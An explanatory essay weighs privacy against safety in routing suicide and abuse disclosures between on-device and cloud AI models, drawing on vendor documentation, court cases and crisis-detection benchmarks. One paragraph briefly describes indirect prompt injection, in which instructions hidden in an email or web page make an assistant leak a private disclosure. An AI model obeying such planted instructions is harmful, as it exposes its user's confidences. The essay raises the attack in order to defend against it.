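# Privacy or safety first? Routing sensitive requests between on-device and cloud AI assistants

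## When do privacy and safety send the same request to different places?

A hybrid AI assistant uses two language models. The on-device model usually has a few billion active parameters (the stored numbers it uses to compute an answer) and runs on the user's phone or computer. The cloud model is larger, runs on servers and receives requests over a network. A router, which can be a fixed rule or a small model, picks which of the two answers. Apple and Google both ship software of this kind, mostly for engineering reasons. A local model works without a connection and costs nothing per request, while a server model can handle longer and harder tasks.

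The choice of model matters more when the request is a disclosure, a message that reveals self-harm, abuse or another serious danger to the user or someone else. People who put privacy first would keep such a message on the device, where the fewest others can read it, while those who put safety first would pass it to whichever model, check or person is most likely to help. Escalation here means sending a request, or something derived from it, from the device to a cloud model, whether or not any person learns of it.

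In an invented case, an adult alone at one in the morning writes to the assistant on their phone that they do not want to be alive. They name their employer, who they say must never find out, and their psychiatrist, and they mention a suicide attempt some years ago. They ask for nothing in particular. The two names could let a stranger work out who is writing. The earlier attempt is probably the most private detail in the message, but anyone judging the danger would want to know about it.

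### From the message to the answer

If the user speaks, the software first turns the speech into text, and the words may leave the phone at this point, before any router has acted. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026 version, which predates the company's new assistant) says that some devices process speech locally and that otherwise the audio goes to Apple's servers. Next, the software gathers context, such as the email or calendar entry the request refers to. The router then picks a model, which writes an answer. Guard models, which are separate classifiers that check for danger, may read the request, the answer or both. The device then shows the answer and often saves the exchange in a history.

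Apple's current system dates from 2026 and uses the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which Apple built with Google. Two of the five models run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, too many for a phone's working memory, so the device keeps them in flash storage and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Apple (2026) limits this larger model to the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the Vision Pro with an M5 chip, and recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, so an iPhone 16 can run only AFM 3 Core.

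The other three models run on servers in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's system for processing requests without storing them or letting Apple read them. AFM 3 Cloud does most of the general work, ADM 3 Cloud makes and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning. A "system orchestrator" coordinates the system, and Apple says it fits responses to the active app and the user's current task, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). Apple also mentions guardrail models for particular languages but doesn't say whether they run on the device, the servers or both.

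How does a request get from one group of models to the other? In its privacy notice of September 2026 Apple gives one criterion: the system may use PCC when a task needs a model with more computational power than the device can provide. The notice of December 2025 was a little more specific. There Apple told users that a model on the device analyses whether the device can complete the task. The later text drops that sentence, which may reflect a change of design or only an edit. (Apple's overview of its models does discuss "routing decisions", but these concern which parts of AFM 3 Core Advanced to load, and have nothing to do with leaving the device.)

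Outside developers can use both kinds of model in their own apps, and Apple (2026) gives them more detail on how to choose. The server model needs a connection, has a daily limit per user and can reason at length before it answers. It accepts about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while the on-device model accepts 4,000, or 8,000 on newer devices. Apple tells developers that both models offer privacy but says nothing more about it, and it does not mention safety.

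Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) announcement says that some features have daily limits because they rely on server models, and that most paid iCloud+ plans raise those limits. MacRumors has since reported that a test version of iOS 27.3 adds daily limits to Siri AI, the new assistant itself. Neither Apple's announcement nor its guidance to developers makes an exception for a person in danger, so a user who had asked too many other things that day could in principle lose access to a route chosen for safety.

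Android's hybrid inference lets each app's developer choose how requests are routed between Gemini Nano on the phone and Google's larger Gemini models in the cloud. Google's *Hybrid inference* guide lists four modes: device only, cloud only, device preferred and cloud preferred. According to Google's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps*, an app that prefers the device uses the cloud if the phone lacks Gemini Nano or the model can't handle that type of request, while an app that prefers the cloud uses the device only when the phone is offline. Each response carries a label that tells the app whether it came from the device or the cloud, but the guide does not require the app to show this to the user.

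In *Experimental hybrid inference and new Gemini models for Android*, an April 2026 post, Google described its hybrid inference as using "a simple rule-based routing approach" and promised more sophisticated routing later. Developers can already write their own rules, and Google suggests basing them on network delay, battery and processor load, and the complexity of the query. *Build intelligent Android apps* (Ezan, Verhoef and Chang, 2026) describes a travel app that translates hotel messages on the phone if they are in English or Korean and sends messages in other languages to the cloud, because the team had verified Gemini Nano's translations in those two languages. A developer could write a similar rule for disclosures, given evidence of which ones the small model handles well enough.

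Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation shows that Android runs safety checks on both the local model's input and its output, all on the phone. The Android Developers Blog (2024) explained that these checks are meant to keep unsafe content from getting through. Such a filter can stop a bad answer, but neither text describes a match passing the user's message to a stronger model or bringing up a helpline.

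The routing criteria that both companies publish cover computing power, length, connection, cost and device support, but not sensitivity or danger. The route for the person writing at one in the morning therefore depends on things that have little to do with their situation. Their message is short and needs no outside tools. Apple does not disclose whether its router judges difficulty by features like these, but if it does, the message would stay on the phone without anyone having decided to keep it there for privacy. An Android chat app that follows Google's advice would instead send the message to a server because it is part of a chat. Google recommends the cloud-only mode for conversations of several turns because the hybrid software joins the whole history into one block of text, in which the small model cannot distinguish the user's words from its own.

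### Sensitivity and risk

A router that considered a request's content would need to rate it on two scales, sensitivity and risk. Sensitivity is how much harm would follow if others learned what the request contained. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm would be if the assistant answered badly. A request can be high on one scale and low on the other, and different combinations call for different treatment. The two scales are easy to confuse. Apple, for instance, describes a safety taxonomy that identifies "sensitive content" to handle with care, which seems to cover both embarrassing and dangerous material.

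Suppose that the privacy rule keeps a request on the device when its sensitivity is high and otherwise has no preference, and that the safety rule escalates a request when its risk is high and otherwise has no preference. The four combinations then look like this, with invented examples:

| Sensitivity | Risk | Example | Privacy rule | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A user asks for a ten-minute pasta timer | No preference | No preference |
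| High | Low | A user wants the spelling corrected in a letter that mentions their HIV status | Keep on device | No preference |
| Low | High | A passer-by asks how to help a stranger who has collapsed in the street | No preference | Escalate |
| High | High | The adult writes at night that they do not want to be alive | Keep on device | Escalate |

Privacy and safety require different routes only in the last row. The letter can stay on the phone, since the worst a weak model is likely to do is miss a typing error. The passer-by's question can go to the best model available, since it reveals almost nothing about the person asking. Under a stricter view of privacy, in which nothing should leave the device without need, the two would also conflict over the passer-by's question. Safety should still take priority there, because the exposure would do very little harm and a wrong answer could do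 a great deal.

The conflict in the last row depends on two further premises, and both can be challenged. The first is that the cloud model, or the checks around it, would handle the message better. If a small model did as well, there would be no safety reason to send the message to the cloud. The second is that the cloud exposes the message to more people than the phone does. Apple in effect denies this for its own servers when it tells developers that both options offer privacy. If Apple is right, the message can go to PCC under both rules whenever the phone has a connection.

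Both scales are also continuous, although the table doesn't show this. Many requests fall between the pasta timer and the night-time message and would be hard for a router to place, such as when someone writes that work has been getting on top of them lately, or asks on behalf of "a friend". The router has to sort requests before it sends anything, and it has to do this on the device, with the device's limited resources, if the sorting itself is not to expose the message.

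### Three meanings of "send it to the cloud"

People who agree that a disclosure should go to the cloud may still want different things from sending it. One is a better answer. In that case, the device sends the conversation to the larger model, which writes a reply without any person needing to read the conversation. The device has to send the content, but not the user's name or address. Testing is needed to establish whether the reply would be better. Apple's published comparisons do not settle this, because they compare AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Cloud each with its 2025 predecessor, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro with AFM 3 Cloud, but do not compare either on-device model with a server model.

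Or they may want a better check for danger. A stronger guard model reads the message, or something derived from it, and returns a verdict, while the on-device model can still write the reply. The device might respond to the verdict by showing a crisis line or switching to a more careful style of answer. The verdict is tiny, perhaps a single label, but a label that marks someone as suicidal is itself sensitive if anybody keeps it.

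Human intervention means telling a person, such as a reviewer, a parent, a chosen contact or an emergency service, about the user's situation. To act, that person would usually need to know who the user is and how to reach them, which a better answer or a better check doesn't require. Human intervention also doesn't depend on a cloud model. A phone could offer to call a friend or a crisis line without one, and a server could answer disclosures without any person learning of them.

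The adult in the example might well accept a better answer from a server, feel uneasy about a check that leaves a label behind, and dread a police officer coming to the door. These attitudes are consistent, but a survey or law that addresses only whether disclosures "should go to the cloud" would not distinguish between them.

### Private from whom?

Privacy also depends on who the user wants to keep a request from, most obviously the provider. On Android there may be two providers: the company that hosts the model and the developer of the app. Google's monitoring console shows developers data on requests answered in the cloud, but not on those answered on the phone. Apple says it may collect the approximate size of each PCC request and response, the features used and the time taken, but that it doesn't link any of this to the user's account.

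Access by the provider's staff is a separate worry, since many people mind a stranger reading their words more than a machine storing them. Apple's Siri terms of February 2026 allowed the company to keep transcripts for up to two years and to review a subset of them, which it could keep for longer. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, only employees bound to confidentiality can listen to audio from users who join a voluntary improvement programme. Apple filed the transcripts under a random identifier that changed several times an hour, which protects someone who asks for the weather but does much less for someone whose request names their employer and their psychiatrist.

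Courts and police can demand the data a provider holds, but a provider that has kept nothing has little to hand over. They can sometimes also seize the phone, so storing data locally does not fully protect it from them. Network observers, such as whoever runs a workplace's Wi-Fi, normally cannot read an encrypted request, but they may see which server a device contacted, when, and roughly how much it sent. An employer may own the phone as well as the network, but even then it could not impose a device-only policy. In the developer-forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management*, from the 2026 test period, an Apple product manager replied that the company provides no way to limit access to on-device features alone, though organisations can turn off individual features that may use PCC.

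People who share the user's home or device may also be able to read a request, whether an on-device or a cloud model answered it. A partner who knows the passcode can open the assistant's history, and the new Siri app uses iCloud to copy that history to the user's other Apple products, perhaps including a tablet that the whole family uses.

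## Why keep a sensitive disclosure on the device?

Most of the people and institutions that might read a disclosure can do so only because a copy exists outside the phone. If the on-device model answers and nothing leaves the phone, the provider has no copy for its staff to review, for hackers to steal, for a court to demand, or for anyone to put to a new use years later.

*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a psychiatric assistant that follows this reasoning. "Zero egress" means that no data leaves the device. The paper calls the principle "privacy by architecture, not by policy". A privacy policy is a company's promise about data it holds, and the company can change the promise or a court can override it. With local processing, the user still has to trust whoever wrote the software, but not whoever runs the servers.

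The argument covers only what stays on the phone, and a local model with access to email, web pages and messaging could still leak a disclosure. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes one way this can happen, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. Any assistant that reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out is vulnerable to this attack. Keeping a disclosure on the device therefore requires restricting the assistant's tools as well as choosing the local model.

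### What happened to conversations that companies kept

OpenAI normally removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. A court order created such a legal reason in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted its logs as evidence. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation of the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

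The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most developers who built products on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their data. Their exemption supports the case for leaving no record, but it also shows that a server can sometimes avoid keeping one as well as a phone can.

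OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after it reached an agreement with the news outlets. *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (MLex, 2025) reports that the agreement still required the company to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. An American who typed a disclosure in June 2025 and deleted it the same night could therefore have left a copy in the preserved data for months or longer. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access this data.

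The publishers also obtained logs. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI tried to limit the sample to conversations that a keyword search connected with the publishers' works. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that chats unrelated to the news can still help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. A user's conversation could therefore become evidence in a dispute the user had no connection to.

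Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests. He thought those interests were sufficiently protected because the sample was small, OpenAI would remove identifying details and a court order limited how the lawyers could use the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones are tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Anthropic had to produce 5 million samples in a similar case brought by music publishers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

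A California judge went further than giving lawyers restricted access to anonymised logs. In December 2026, in lawsuits over a mass shooting, she ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The shooter, an 18-year-old, had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February and then herself. OpenAI wanted to keep the logs secret, but the judge found that it had not given compelling reasons and noted that the press had already published many of the conversations. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

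Few disclosures will attract that kind of attention. The case also points to a drawback of local processing. The victims' families and the provincial government allege negligence, and a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. If she had had the same conversations with a local model that kept no history, nobody could now check what it told her.

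Government requests for what people wrote to ChatGPT are growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 13 requests for content. The report for the second half of 2025 lists 75, and OpenAI provided data in response to 62. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received only two in the second half of 2025. These numbers are tiny compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI has preserved, so the police will almost certainly never ask for any particular disclosure.

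Someone in a custody battle or a dispute with an employer may have more to fear from the other side's lawyers. OpenAI (2026) publishes instructions for serving civil subpoenas for user data, and says that, where the law allows, it will tell users before it discloses anything. It is harder to measure from outside how much staff read users' conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users make the so far unproven claim that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

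The best-known case of reuse did not involve a court or the police. Crisis Text Line, a US charity that supports people in distress by text message, shared anonymised data from their conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had spun off and partly owned. Loris made AI software for customer service teams. Within days of Politico reporting on the arrangement in January 2022, the charity ended it and asked Loris to delete the data. The charity told the BBC that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020 (*Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*).

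In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line maintained that it had been open about the relationship and had removed personal details. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, replied that commercial use of such messages was unethical no matter how thoroughly personal details had been removed. The charity's own board came to agree that the sharing was wrong, according to *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, an account by a founding member. There had been no break-in. The charity itself had used messages that people sent to get help for a second purpose, and its public statements about the practice had not prepared them for it.

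### Would people say less if they expected someone to be watching?

While these cases involve harm to people who had already disclosed something, the deterrence argument concerns people who never do. A guard model on a server can only catch what users write, so if the people in most danger also have the most to lose from exposure, monitoring may stop the people it is meant to find from writing. Crisis Text Line gave a version of this argument when it ended its relationship with Loris, saying that its service works because texters trust it.

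Bandara and colleagues apply the argument to the armed forces. They cite surveys in which service members with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or alcohol problems avoided care more often than the general population. The main reasons were stigma and fear that disclosure would damage their careers or security clearances. Bandara and colleagues expect similar caution among prisoners, who may worry about parole hearings, and among refugees who distrust official records. However, they collected no data on disclosure themselves and don't give sample sizes or effect sizes for the surveys.

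The military surveys apply only partly to an assistant on someone's phone. A soldier who keeps quiet in front of an army doctor fears that their commanding officer, who has power over them, will find out. The adult in the invented case, who says their employer must never find out, is in much the same position. For that adult, the surveys are fairly good evidence that the prospect of human intervention could keep a person silent. They are much weaker evidence that escalation alone could do so, since someone who dreads a call to their employer may not care which computer wrote the answer.

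Deterrence also depends on what people believe the software does, which may differ from what it actually does. Users won't hold back because a message goes to a server if they don't know that it does, and those who assume that every chatbot reports to somebody won't open up just because the model is local. Keeping the conversation on the phone would bring in more disclosures only if the assistant told users about it and they believed it. Some people confide in cloud services anyway, as the Tumbler Ridge user did.

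The recall a local detector needs depends heavily on how many people monitoring silences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in danger use an assistant. If they know that a server checks their messages, 60 write about the danger, and a server detector with a recall of 90 per cent (it catches nine in ten real crises) finds 54. If they trust that nothing leaves the phone, 80 write, and a local detector needs a recall of only 67.5 per cent to find as many. But if monitoring silences four people instead of twenty, 76 write despite it, the server detector finds about 68, and the local detector needs a recall of 85.5 per cent to match it. Surveys of soldiers don't show which of these situations is closer to the truth. An experiment that varied what users were told about monitoring, and then measured what they disclosed, would provide much better evidence.

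### A psychiatric assistant that can run entirely on the phone

In April 2026, Bandara and colleagues presented an assistant that is mainly for clinicians but has a self-screening mode for patients. It combines three small open models, Google's Gemma (2 billion parameters), Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (1.5 billion). The team trained each one further on conversations between psychiatrists and patients, then compressed them to fit on a phone. Together the models take up about 4.9 gigabytes of storage and 5.7 gigabytes of working memory, nearly all that a phone with 6 gigabytes has.

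Each model reads the conversation and proposes a diagnosis, with a confidence score and the symptoms that support it. The software adds up the votes for each diagnosis, giving more weight to confident ones, and checks the leading diagnosis against official diagnostic criteria, counting only symptoms that at least two models cited. If the models disagree widely, the clinician sees a low-confidence warning. Patients receive feedback on their answers but no diagnostic label. Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm trigger a prompt on the phone that points to human help and sends nothing to a server.

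Users choose between three modes. "Private AI" runs on the device, "Cloud AI" uses a server, and the third connects to OpenAI through the user's own account. The paper recommends the private mode for all psychiatric work, and a label under each answer shows whether it came from the private or the cloud mode. This choice is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that zero egress is "not a configurable option", because the guarantee holds only in the private mode and a clinician in a hurry can switch to another.

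The paper's abstract claims that the local version diagnoses about as accurately as the team's earlier server system. But the paper reports no accuracy figures for the local version, even though the team had set aside 84 conversations for testing. The only performance figures are response times, which the team estimated by eye from a recording of one demonstration on an unspecified phone. The smaller version of Gemma took 7.5 to 8 seconds to start answering, against 2.5 to 3 seconds for the cloud mode. The team calls these figures preliminary. They did not time the three models working together, test any messages from people in crisis or examine whether patients disclose more in the private mode. They have shown that someone can build such an app. They plan a trial at an army health centre in Virginia, where the question about disclosure would be especially relevant.

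### How good does a private answer have to be?

People who favour local processing can answer the objection that a bad answer is useless even if it is private. They can argue that how good the local answer has to be depends on what the user would otherwise have done. It only has to be better than no answer if the user would have told no one. If the user would have asked a cloud model, the local answer has to be about as good as the cloud model's, after allowing for the harm that exposure might have done.

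A designer who must pick one rule for everybody has to add up the effects on both groups. If the invented figures of 60 and 80 disclosures hold, and exposure itself does no harm, local processing does at least as much good in total as the cloud when its answers help each person at least three quarters as much. At three quarters, the 60 people who would have written anyway each lose a quarter of the benefit, and the 20 who would have stayed silent gain just enough to offset that loss. Any harm from exposure lowers this threshold. Many people would still object to giving the first group worse help for the sake of the second, and fairly if the first group never agreed to it.

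The local model must also meet a minimum standard for extra disclosures to do any good. It has to recognise most disclosures, including indirect ones, avoid making the danger worse and offer a way to reach a person who can help. An answer that encourages someone to hurt themselves, or agrees that nobody would miss them, is worse than no answer. If the model's replies did more harm than good on average, having more people confide in it would increase the harm.

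Offering help is the easiest part to do locally. The phone can store text written in advance by clinicians, along with a crisis line number that the user can call with one tap, so the size of the model hardly matters. But the phone must first detect the danger, and a small model may well miss it when someone only hints at it. The case for local processing depends largely on how often that happens.

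## How much worse do small on-device models handle a crisis?

To handle a disclosure well, an assistant must recognise that the user may be in danger and then respond helpfully. A model can do one without the other. For example, it may correctly label a message as suicidal when a tester asks it to, yet respond to the same message in conversation with tips for better sleep. In a hybrid assistant, failing to recognise the danger is the more serious failure, because nothing then triggers the phone to escalate or to show its prepared text and crisis line.

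The phone's limits could weaken both abilities. A model with fewer parameters has less room to learn rarer ways of expressing distress, such as dark jokes, slang or private codes. Compression makes each parameter less precise. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) rounded the numbers in a 4-billion-parameter model to about four bits each, which shrank it to 2.33 gigabytes and let it run on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. Rounding would probably matter most for messages close to the line between danger and ordinary sadness.

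A short context cuts off the start of a long conversation. Apple's on-device model accepts 4,000 tokens on older devices, or roughly 3,000 English words. If the assistant's replies average 200 words (an invented figure), 20 of them exceed that limit, even without the user's messages. The software then has to drop or summarise the beginning, and an early remark about not eating may be gone by the time the user mentions not sleeping. Phones also produce text more slowly than fast servers, and people expect a reply within seconds. A large model on a server can use part of that time to reason about what a message implies, while a phone has to answer almost at once or keep the user waiting.

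### Tests on single messages

*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts. Four mental health professionals had labelled the posts for seven kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and child abuse, and noted whether each danger was ongoing or past. The table shows how often the open models gave exactly the same labels as the professionals.

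| Model family | Smaller version | Exact match | Larger version | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | 8 billion | 50.2% | 70 billion | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 58.5% | 72 billion | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 66.3% | 14 billion | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 62.2% | 27 billion | 59.0% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion | 68.8% | 120 billion | 76.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which run only in the cloud, both reached about 82 per cent. Larger models usually did better, but the larger Gemma did worse than the smaller one, probably because it raised more false alarms. Newer small models can also outperform older large ones. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters agreed with the professionals slightly more often than Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, although it missed more of the dangers.

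Exact-match scoring is stricter than a phone needs, because it gives no credit to a model that confuses a passive wish to die with active planning, even though the phone should offer a crisis line in both cases. Recall is a better measure here. Averaged over all the labels, so that rare dangers count as much as common ones, recall was 51 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 88 per cent for GPT-5. The true gap may be a little smaller, because an expert rechecked 131 posts on which GPT and Claude had disagreed with the original labels, and any corrections were likely to move the labels towards those two models' answers.

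Large models had trouble identifying abuse as well. GPT-5 caught 78 per cent of the posts about ongoing child abuse, but only 54 per cent of the posts it flagged were actually about that. Byun and colleagues found that models tended to label any sexual incident involving a minor as child abuse, even when the other person was also a child.

The smallest model in that test has 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as AFM 3 Core. Zhang and colleagues tested several models nearer to AFM 3 Core's size, also on Reddit posts. Those with about 1 billion parameters often failed even to answer in the requested format. Menta, their own 4-billion model, did much better after further training, and on stress and depression it roughly matched two larger models trained for mental health. (The paper gives the larger models' sizes as 7 and 11 billion parameters in one place and 13 billion in another.)

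Menta fell well behind the larger models on tasks about suicide. It distinguished posts about suicidal thoughts from posts about depression with 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 72 and 68 per cent for the larger models. Guessing would have been right about half the time. In another task, the models judged whether a Reddit user showed any sign of suicide risk. Menta was right for 51 per cent of users, and the larger models for 73 and 87 per cent. Labelling every user as at risk would have been right for about 78 per cent, which is better than Menta and one of the larger models.

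Menta was trained to do equally well on rare and common labels, which can lower overall accuracy and may explain part of this result. The length of the texts may also explain some of it. They averaged about 1,800 tokens per user in the second task and little more than 100 in the other datasets.

### When the signs build up slowly

People often reveal distress to an assistant over several messages, while a single post usually contains everything its writer wants to say. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) covers suicide risk in Chinese group chats, where smaller open models again performed much worse than larger ones. Removing the surrounding conversation hurt most models' performance more than hiding every word related to suicide. A filter that reads one message at a time therefore misses much of the evidence, even with a good keyword list.

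In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how assistants respond when the same signs appear gradually. They wrote scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse with three community mental health support workers in London. In each scenario, a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and drops five hints of trouble, either all in the 21st message or one at a time over the 21 messages. Two of the support workers decided how firmly an assistant should respond in each case, and they expected almost as firm a response when the hints came gradually.

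Across more than 7,400 conversations, the models did much worse when the hints were scattered than when they came together. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard 59 per cent of the time when the hints came together and 3 per cent when they were scattered. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met it only 3 to 6 per cent of the time with scattered hints. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97 to 87 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 68 to 59 per cent. The standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71 per cent of the scattered cases. A Claude model graded the replies, which might cast doubt on the ranking, but one of the researchers checked 80 of the grades without knowing whether the hints had been scattered and agreed closely with them.

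The study tested no phone models, so it can't show how much worse a small one would do. It shows that escalating a conversation to a large model may help very little if the signs are scattered and the model is poor at connecting them. Peart and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off and without the extra instructions and filters that finished products have, so the products may do better.

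They also describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues that suggests a simple remedy. Three assistants intervened appropriately in 50 per cent of cases when a user's messages came as a five-turn conversation, but in 87.5 per cent when the researchers combined the messages into one prompt. That prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements, which may account for some of the gain. A phone could similarly collect the user's messages from time to time, without the assistant's long replies, and check them together. Twenty short messages would fit easily into 4,000 tokens.

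### Is it size or safety training?

Large cloud models tend to come from companies that have worked hard on safety training, so their lead can't all be due to size. Tests of how models reply to people in distress suggest that training matters a great deal. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) compares five general models. One of them, gpt-5-nano, gave inappropriate or harmful replies to 1.2 per cent of messages about suicidal thoughts and 1.7 per cent of those about self-harm. It is the smallest member of the GPT-5 family, though it still runs on OpenAI's servers. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the largest share of inappropriate replies.

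Peart and colleagues cite another comparison, by Wei and colleagues, in which simulated users gave indirect, culturally specific signs of suicide risk over 15 turns. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6 per cent of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3 per cent and GPT-5 in 41.7 per cent. GPT-4o did only slightly better than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and nearly all the improvement came with GPT-5, which differed from both in much more than size.

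The comparisons within model families are fairly good evidence that size itself helps a model recognise danger in a single post. The evidence on what helps a model answer well is weaker and points more towards training. A developer could settle the matter by giving a model with 3 billion parameters and one with 100 billion the same safety training, then testing both on the same conversations.

Neither Byun and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested AFM 3 Core or Gemini Nano. Apple and Google train these models in their own ways and add their own checks, so the scores of other small models are only a rough guide to how an iPhone or Android phone would respond. Scores for each company's on-device and server models on the same disclosures, including long conversations, would be the most useful evidence.

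### OpenAI's answer: send it to a model that reasons

OpenAI already sends some disclosures to a stronger model, although both models run on its servers. It announced the change in September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had begun to route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models like GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI said it did this because the model follows its safety guidelines more consistently. A phone using the same rule would have to detect distress with its small model first, so it would escalate the obvious cases but keep many of the subtle ones on the device.

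The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the ChatGPT responses that fell short of its own standards by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI made most of the measurements itself. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* attributes the 65 per cent drop for suicide and self-harm to internal figures, while clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found 52 per cent fewer problematic answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of about 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 77 per cent for the previous GPT-5.

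These figures compare versions of a model, so they do not show how much the routing helped. Measuring that would require comparing similar conversations that OpenAI did and did not reroute.

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (heise online misreported this as a share of conversations). The estimate leaves out people who only hint at suicidal intent, and an assistant built into a phone may attract a different mix of requests. Still, it gives an idea of how rarely a detector would encounter a real crisis and how many ordinary messages it would have to avoid flagging.

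In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was working to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations. It later introduced "safety summaries", which record warning signs so that the model can consider them later in the same conversation and in future ones. OpenAI says experts helped it decide when to create a summary and how long the model should use it. A phone could store such a summary without sending it anywhere, which would give the on-device model a memory that a server without stored records lacks.

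### Can a small specialist close the gap?

A small guard model trained only to recognise crises may do so better than the phone's general chat model. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes two such classifiers, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, built for the digital health company Sword Health. For the test, ten psychologists played patients in chats with a therapy model, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages.

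When set to catch 90 per cent of the dangerous messages, the 4-billion-parameter MindGuard wrongly flagged 4.1 per cent of the safe ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a general guard model with 120 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 8.4 per cent. Its 20-billion version flagged 82 per cent and Meta's 1-billion Llama Guard 3 flagged 71 per cent, so both would be useless at that setting. The test favours MindGuard, because Sword Health wrote the definitions of danger used both to train its classifiers and to run the test. Only about 42 of the messages were dangerous, which is too few to rank models whose scores are close. But the result shows that a model small enough for a recent phone can match a far larger general one at a narrow task.

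False alarms remain a problem because real crises are rare. At that setting, the 4-billion-parameter model would have caught about 38 dangerous messages and raised about 45 false alarms. Those figures come from therapy-style chats, a quarter of which contained some danger, so its precision would be much lower on everyday requests, where danger is rarer. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. If someone was joking, a crisis line number under the reply is a small annoyance, but a message to their family is more serious.

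Training on crisis examples doesn't always raise recall. When Byun and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama further on posts that other models had labelled, its exact matches rose by five percentage points, but its average recall fell by more than three. They think the model became too cautious about applying labels and had seen too few examples of the rarer dangers. More data may help. *RSD-15K* (2025), which introduces a suicide-risk dataset, argues from its experiments that a larger dataset can make up for a smaller model.

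Indirect language is harder to detect, even for a specialist model. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a lightweight open classifier from the Canadian research institute Mila. The classifier was almost perfect on 1,200 artificial examples, but its recall was about 89 per cent on a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded ones. Support for multi-turn conversations is planned but not yet available.

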